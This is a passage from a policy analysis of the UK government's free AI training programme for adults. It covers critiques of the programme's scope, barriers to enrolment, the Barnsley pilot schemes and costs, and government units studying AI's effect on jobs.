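| Negotiate how their workplace uses AI | No | No |

Skills England could therefore borrow three or four lines from a list the government helped develop. Neither list covers negotiation, which Carmi and colleagues identify as missing, along with people's rights and the choice not to use AI. In the recruitment example, the office worker may spot the unfair shortlist but not know how to object to it.

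The government already accepts the broader idea for children. In a January 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government would embed digital, media and AI literacy across the national curriculum. Policy Connect's *Skills in the Age of AI* had recommended compulsory AI literacy for pupils aged seven to 18, covering ethics, misinformation and privacy. The UK was also one of 193 countries that adopted UNESCO's standard on AI ethics in 2021, which includes public awareness and literacy among its ten principles, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*.

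Neither the government nor the campaigners have shown that their kind of teaching changes what people do at work. Even so, a programme meant to reach 10 million workers could offer a second short course on rights and fairness.

### The IPPR's criticism

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, made a different objection on the day of the launch. Cress's BBC report, *Government offers UK adults free AI training for work*, quoted IPPR senior research fellow Roa Powell as saying that skills for the age of AI "can't be reduced to short ...". In a longer extract from the report on Briefly, a news digest, Powell said workers also need support to build judgement, critical thinking, physical skills, leadership and confidence.

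The IPPR argues that AI will change jobs, so workers need abilities that stay useful as it does. Its March 2024 paper, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, estimated that the generative AI of the time could affect 11% of the tasks workers do, rising to 59% if companies built it more deeply into their systems. Knowing how to prompt a chatbot is useful before that deeper integration. Afterwards, the firm's software may do the task without anyone writing a prompt, and workers are needed to handle unusual cases, deal with people or do physical work.

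The 8 million figure is the IPPR's worst case, and other scenarios in the same study had large gains in wages and output. The government also never claimed that a foundation course was all a worker would need. Powell's criticism applies more to the balance of the policy, because the largest offer to adults teaches the least of what the IPPR lists. In a later report, the IPPR argued more broadly that ministers focus on speeding up AI growth without explaining how it would improve most people's lives.

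### Who is likely to enrol

Voluntary online courses tend to attract people who are already comfortable online. Having to register on the Hub, and often again with a course provider, may deter someone who rarely uses email.

Many people are in that position or close to it. Raconteur's *The UK wants to train millions in AI* cites research suggesting that half of working-age adults cannot do all 20 basic digital tasks for work. This is a strict measure, since someone who can do 19 still falls short. The article also cites the Digital Poverty Alliance's finding that half of low-income families lack access to digital technology. That presumably includes families with an old phone or a poor connection, because few British households are entirely offline.

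Cisco is one of the programme's partners, and its head in the UK and Ireland, Sarah Walker, said in the UK government's launch press release that AI could unlock human potential "only if we improve basic digital literacy". The same release pointed people towards Skills for Life, a campaign that offers thousands of free or subsidised courses, including ones in essential digital skills. The campaign is a sensible place to send beginners, but they have to realise that they need it.

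Some people need help in person. The government's £11.9 million Digital Inclusion Innovation Fund supported 85 community projects in England, including an Age UK project in Westminster that taught older people about AI. Narayan told Parliament that the fund would end by 31 March 2026, two months after the courses opened to every adult. In July, Libraries Connected, which represents public libraries, wrote to Narayan asking for investment in community AI literacy (Eichler, 2026, *Government urged to invest in community AI literacy*). Libraries stand to gain from such funding, but they also have computers and staff, and some of their visitors own neither a laptop nor a printer.

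Nobody outside government can tell how many digitally excluded people the Hub has reached. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of its users came from the priority groups in the government's Digital Inclusion Action Plan. Baroness Lloyd's answer in April, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, gave no figure. Officials could probably have given a partial one, because the priority groups include older and disabled people and PwC's contract required it to collect equality data on people who registered.

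Time is an obstacle for people who have the skills. At the 2026 adult minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, a 20-minute course costs an employer about £4 in wages and the nine-hour course about £114. Few firms would refuse to pay £4, but a care worker or shop assistant also needs someone to cover for them. If the employer won't arrange cover, the worker has to study after a shift. In Great Britain, only employees of organisations with at least 250 people have a legal right to request time off for training, and the employer does not have to pay for it.

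Staff of very small firms have the least protection, and they usually have no training manager to tell them about the courses. A four-person firm loses a quarter of its workforce while one person studies. Incentives for employers could help staff find time to study, but a plumber who works alone would still have to give up paid work to take a longer course.

### The Barnsley schemes

The government's projects in Barnsley are much better designed for these groups. The Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training* (2026) announced the first two in August, and the department added four more in November.

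| Scheme | Who it is for | Training | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Career Launchpad | Residents of any age who want AI-related jobs | Six months linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship, with paid placements | Over £400,000 |
| Getting Job Ready with AI | Jobseekers referred by Jobcentre Plus | Finding roles, improving CVs and practising interviews with AI | Not published |
| Barnsley College | Hospital and social care staff, and the wider community | Taster sessions in mobile units | Share of £800,000 |
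| Atheni | 140 people at six firms, most aged 40 or over | AI shaped around each firm's own documents | Share of £800,000 |
| Fossu (Ignite AI) | 100 residents, including women returning to work and young people | Using AI to solve problems for local businesses and communities | Share of £800,000 |
| Optimise Cyber Solutions | 20 small businesses | Help with putting AI into practice safely | Share of £800,000 |

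The mobile units and paid placements address part of the time problem, but people with the weakest digital skills may still miss out because the jobseeker pilot is for those "already comfortable using technology in everyday life".

This kind of help is expensive. If the four November projects split the £800,000 equally, Atheni would receive about £1,430 for each person and Fossu £2,000. Training 10 million workers at Atheni's rate would cost over £14 billion. The government can't simply repeat what it is doing in Barnsley everywhere, but it could use the intensive schemes for people the website is unlikely to reach. It also plans to publish the Launchpad's curriculum for free, so that colleges elsewhere can use it instead of paying to develop their own.

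The projects are too new to have results. Dearden, the Minister for the Future of Work, said workers should "have the skills to help shape how [AI] is used", which is close to the request in the open letters. The published descriptions are mostly about using AI to get work done, and it is not clear how much time learners will spend on shaping its use.

### Workers whose jobs AI may remove

A foundation course may help a worker keep a job that changes, but it is of limited help to someone whose job disappears. A payroll clerk who learns to use AI may work faster, but if the employer then automates the payroll, the clerk needs a new occupation and an income while training for it. Euan Blair of Multiverse, which sells training, called AI upskilling "the best possible insurance policy" against automation, but unlike insurance, it provides no income after a job loss.

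Kendall launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit alongside the courses to study these effects. The unit was to monitor how AI affects the economy and jobs, advise on when new policies were needed and lead a programme of work across departments. A review hosted by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, had recommended a unit of this kind a year earlier, according to IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026).

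An expert panel from business, universities, civil society and trade unions would support the unit. The government named five members: the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Abigail Gilbert of IFOW, Naomi Weir of the CBI, and Mike Clancy, who leads the trade union Prospect. Carmi and colleagues complained that the government mentioned union input without naming any unions. The government did name Prospect as part of this panel, but there is no sign that the union helped design the courses.

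The unit's main publication, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), came out on the unit's first day. It uses IMF estimates that sort jobs by exposure and complementarity. Exposure is how far AI could do or assist with a job's tasks. Complementarity is how likely AI is to help the worker rather than replace them, given factors such as personal responsibility and the consequences of mistakes.

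| Type of job | Share of UK workers |
|---|---|
| High exposure, high complementarity | 35% |
| High exposure, low complementarity | 32% |
| Low exposure | 33% |

If the programme's 10 million learners resembled the workforce, about 3.2 million of them would be in the middle row, where AI is most likely to take over tasks. These workers have the most reason to want more than training in writing prompts. The assessment warns that researchers have not extensively tested such measures against actual job outcomes, so 3.2 million is a rough estimate of how many learners are at risk, not a forecast of job losses.

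The evidence on hiring was mixed. McKinsey found that between 2022 and 2025 UK job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and 21% in less exposed ones. Another British study linked greater exposure to a 3.9% fall in job postings, which recovered after about 20 months. Danish research found no measurable effect on the pay or hours of workers whose employers adopted AI. Interest rates began to rise before ChatGPT appeared and hit finance and technology firms hard, so they could explain part of the fall in hiring. The unit concluded that hiring was falling faster in exposed jobs but that nobody had shown that AI was the cause.

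The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study, released when the unit launched, that tested how much AI speeds up common tasks for a representative sample of UK workers. The unit also planned to publish regular indicators, such as job adverts in occupations exposed to AI and outcomes for young workers. It appears to have published none under its own name before it became part of the AI Economics Institute on 8 June 2026, just over four months after its launch.

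The change gave the work more money and better data. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), a ministerial answer from November, puts the institute's funding in the latest Budget at £23 million. The institute also inherited the unit's data partnership with LinkedIn. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the institute as "not a policy-setting body", whereas the unit was meant to coordinate a response as well as study the problem. Coordinating the response now seems to fall to Dearden and an AI taskforce that Narayan leads.

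Ministers still cite the courses when asked about AI's effect on jobs. In November, the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked twice about AI and entry-level work. The employment minister, Andrew Western, cited AI Skills Boost both times, along with apprenticeships and AI placements for young people. In his first answer, he said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". That may be true, but it may not answer her question, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without replacing anyone. In his second answer, published in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), he said the government was monitoring both job creation and displacement.

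On the day of that second answer, Kendall (2026) wrote more bluntly as a backbencher in *Prepare or decline* that some jobs would "disappear altogether" and that jobs were arguably a more immediate concern than AI's existential risks.

### Prospect's case for a workforce plan

Prospect represents engineers, scientists, technology workers and other specialists. In the January press release, Clancy welcomed the chance to serve on the panel but said workers would benefit from AI only if the government and employers prepared people for the change and the workforce had "a real voice in the process".

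Clancy also asked for a coordinated workforce plan, because cutting junior jobs now could cause a shortage of senior staff later. An accountancy firm that uses AI instead of trainees saves money this year, but in ten years it will need experienced accountants, who all start as trainees. Each firm can hope to hire people its rivals trained, but if they all do this, too few people will be trained. Individual firms have little reason to fund junior posts alone, so a government plan could set targets for these posts or share their cost.

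Nobody knows how many senior accountants the country will need in ten years. AI may be doing much of their work by then too, and a plan based on today's careers could train people for jobs that no longer exist. This uncertainty is a good reason to revise the plan often, but a weaker reason to have no plan, because a shortage of experienced staff would take years to repair.

The government largely agrees with Clancy on the second condition. In its interim response to the AI Champions' plans, it wrote that firms adopt technology faster and more effectively "when workers are involved in how technology is introduced and used". The AI Economics Institute has promised to continue the unit's contact with trade unions. It has agreed a formal statement of collaboration, including a working group, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but it announced no equivalent for unions in its launch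 document.

Workers' existing rights to consultation don't fully cover the loss of junior jobs either. British employers generally have to consult staff representatives before making 20 or more people redundant within 90 days. A firm that leaves junior posts unfilled makes nobody redundant, so it can cut entry-level jobs without consulting anyone.
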